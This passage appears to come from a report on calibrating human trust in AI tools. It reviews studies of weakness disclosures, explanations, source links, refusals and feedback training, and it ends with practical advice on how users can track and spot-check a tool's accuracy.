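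### Telling users where a system fails

Telling users about a system's weaknesses should raise the functional specificity of their trust, provided they can recognise the cases where those weaknesses apply. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested short statements about particular groups of cases, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

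The study's 225 participants judged hotel reviews, satellite images or birds. Each task had 30 items. The simulated AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items but only 3 of the 10 items from two groups where it was weak. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answers, and some also saw a description whenever an item belonged to one of the weak groups.

The descriptions worked best for birds. People could tell two kinds of woodpecker apart on their own, did worse when they saw only the AI's answers, and recovered when they also saw a warning in a description. On hotel reviews, the descriptions did not improve accuracy in the groups where the AI was weak, and the benefit seemed to come from people relying more on the AI for the ordinary reviews, which carried no warning. On satellite images, where people were about 90% accurate alone, neither the AI nor the descriptions changed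 overall accuracy significantly.

In two of the three tasks, people who saw descriptions were significantly more accurate than people without AI. But their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than that of people who saw only the AI's answers in any of the three tasks. With about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

In the review task, participants could easily have used the descriptions to do better. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time on one kind of review, the opposite of its answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who accepted the AI's answers on ordinary reviews and reversed them in both weak groups would have got 26 of 30 right, compared with 22 for someone who always copied the AI. On average, participants did worse than they would have by copying. An instruction to choose the other answer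 might have helped them more than a percentage.

General warnings are easier to write, but there is less evidence that they work. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 15 predictions by an AI that classifies skin lesions to 418 people in the UK. Beforehand, some saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, and one group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction. In only about half of the analyses, this warning affected ratings of individual cases, mainly compared with people who had seen no examples. It had no reliable effect on trust in the system as a whole.

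Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular cases people saw mattered far more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well case-by-case trust was calibrated, and the introduction about 3%. Part of that gap comes from the measure, which compares each person's ratings with benchmarks that include the AI's accuracy on that person's set. Calibration scores would therefore differ between sets even if everyone gave identical ratings. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introduction a further 5.4%.

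Calibration also failed to improve over the 15 cases, as we should expect when only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses. The disclosed weakness was hard to use because a person looking at one photograph can't tell whether a slightly brighter version would have changed the result. Guidance about language models has also had mixed results, for example in the 2025 study on teaching people a model's errors.

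### Understanding how the system works

Wischnewski and colleagues distinguish aids that describe a system's capabilities from those that describe its process. Lee and See recommended both, but a user can understand how a machine works without knowing when it fails.

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI assistant that suggested sentences. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant produced its suggestions. The researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

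The researchers expected the longer video to make people better at controlling the assistant. People who watched it understood the system better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more errors, a moderate difference of 0.67 standard deviations. They also accepted more flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters. Ratings of relevance, flow and tone did not differ between the groups.

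Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the assistant may have led people to trust it too much. The video could have contributed by explaining that the system filtered suggestions before showing them. Viewers might reasonably have assumed that the filter removed mistakes, which it did not.

But the result needs replicating. In a pilot with eight people, the difference went the other way. Errors appeared in 11% of the suggestions accepted by those who knew how the system worked, compared with 22% for the others. In the main study, 42% of the people who watched the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group. The researchers found no significant effect of native language, but with 48 people they could have missed one. The experiment is better evidence that explaining how a system works doesn't guarantee careful use than that it causes careless use.

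### Explanations, sources and thinking first

An explanation of a particular answer could help a user by containing a mistake she can spot or by showing that the answer depends on something she knows to be false. In Kim's experiment, however, explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. In Schemmer's hotel experiment, highlighting the words behind the advice did at least reduce under-reliance.

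Links to sources worked better in Kim's experiment, reducing reliance on wrong answers. A source is evidence from outside the model, so a user who opens it can find out that the answer is wrong. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support the answer, and Warren and colleagues cite research in which people often did not open the links. In the dermatology experiment, physicians resisted nearly all the wrong answers they judged unsupported, but often gave in to those they thought a source supported.

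Some interfaces make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports that this may reduce over-reliance but takes effort. Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that it can also improve joint performance. But *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites a test in which several aids for language models reduced over-reliance without improving people's ability to rely on the right answers.

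Both outcomes are plausible. Thinking first gives a knowledgeable user something to compare with the AI's answer, so a disagreement can alert her to an error, but a user who knows nothing about the subject can only guess and may then defend that guess. If a tool saves three minutes per task and thinking first takes four, users would do better to reserve the prompt to think first for tasks where a mistake would do serious harm.

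### Refusals to answer

A model that declines to answer when its confidence is low protects users who would otherwise accept every answer. If model A in the earlier table declined whenever its confidence was 55%, the accuracy of the answers it gave would rise from 75% to 85%. But this would apply the same threshold to every user. A user with a break-even accuracy of 50% would have benefited from the withheld answers, while one with a break-even accuracy of 90% should still reject the answers given with 75% confidence.

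Refusals are also ambiguous. In ConfidenceBench, most refusals came on questions such as which word comes fifth in a chapter of a famous novel, and most of those refusals were about copyright rather than doubt. A user who took them as admissions of ignorance would have misjudged what the model knew. The Anthropic models and the newer Gemini models almost never refused, and expressed doubt through lower confidence scores. This lets the user decide how much confidence is enough to rely on an answer, but she has to interpret the score.

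### Practice with feedback

Feedback is the most direct remedy for misplaced trust, and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues it made people follow an adviser's record. Li and colleagues got a less encouraging result. In their second experiment, another 126 people worked through the same ten practice photographs, but learned the right answer each time and saw the AI's overall accuracy at the end. The researchers also told them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated.

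With the overconfident AI, this support lowered the over-reliance rate from 41% to 32% but raised the under-reliance rate from 73% to 80%. The gain in accuracy hardly changed, from 7.2 points to 8.0. The support did not significantly help people with the other two AIs either. So it acted mostly like the general warning at the start of this section, lowering reliance on both good and bad advice.

Li and colleagues explain that once people learned that the AI's confidence was wrong, they also lost trust in its answers, which were as accurate as before. An example that participants read may have added to this distrust. It illustrated overconfidence with an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the gap for the AI in the study was only 10. Someone who subtracted 20 points from the AI's average confidence of 80% would have expected it to be right 60%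 of the time, below the 65% people achieved alone. The example can't be the whole explanation, because people with the underconfident AI read one that should have raised their trust, yet still rejected about as much good advice.

Ten examples are also too few to learn much about where an AI fails. The experiment combined brief practice with a label for the AI, so it doesn't show what months of feedback on a user's own work would do.

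### What a user can do alone

A user can supply much of that feedback herself by keeping a record. For each answer she checks, she can note the kind of task, the model's version, the model's stated confidence if she asked for it, and whether the answer was right. Even within one subject, she should separate tasks that seem to differ in reliability, such as finding a figure in a document and judging which figure matters.

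If she records only the answers that were easy to check, the tool will look more reliable than it is. To avoid this, she can choose answers at random, for instance by rolling a die for each one and thoroughly checking those that get a six. In 60 answers she would make about ten careful checks, including some she would otherwise have avoided. If she also records the tool's stated confidence, she can eventually build her own version of the calibration table and use it to discount the scores.

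Testing the tool on questions with known answers is quicker. A bookkeeper could give it last year's invoices, including some that caused trouble, and keep the set to retest each new version. Private material is best because, as Michael and colleagues warn, models' training data may include the answers to published tests.

An error-free test is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A tool with a 10% error rate has about a 4% chance of answering 30 test questions correctly, so 30 right answers make an error rate above 10% unlikely but don't rule out 5%. It takes about 300 right answers in a row to make an error rate above 1% equally unlikely. The lawyer who should check a citation unless the chance that it is invented is below 1 in 200 would need about 600, and looking up each case is easier.

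The amount of checking should also depend on the stakes, as in the earlier example of a paragraph whose mistakes take an hour or a day to fix. She can estimate the chance of an error from her record. A two-minute check that would prevent an hour's loss is worthwhile when that chance is above 1 in 30, so she can skip it on tasks where the tool has been right 98% of the time but should make it where the tool has been right 90% of the time.
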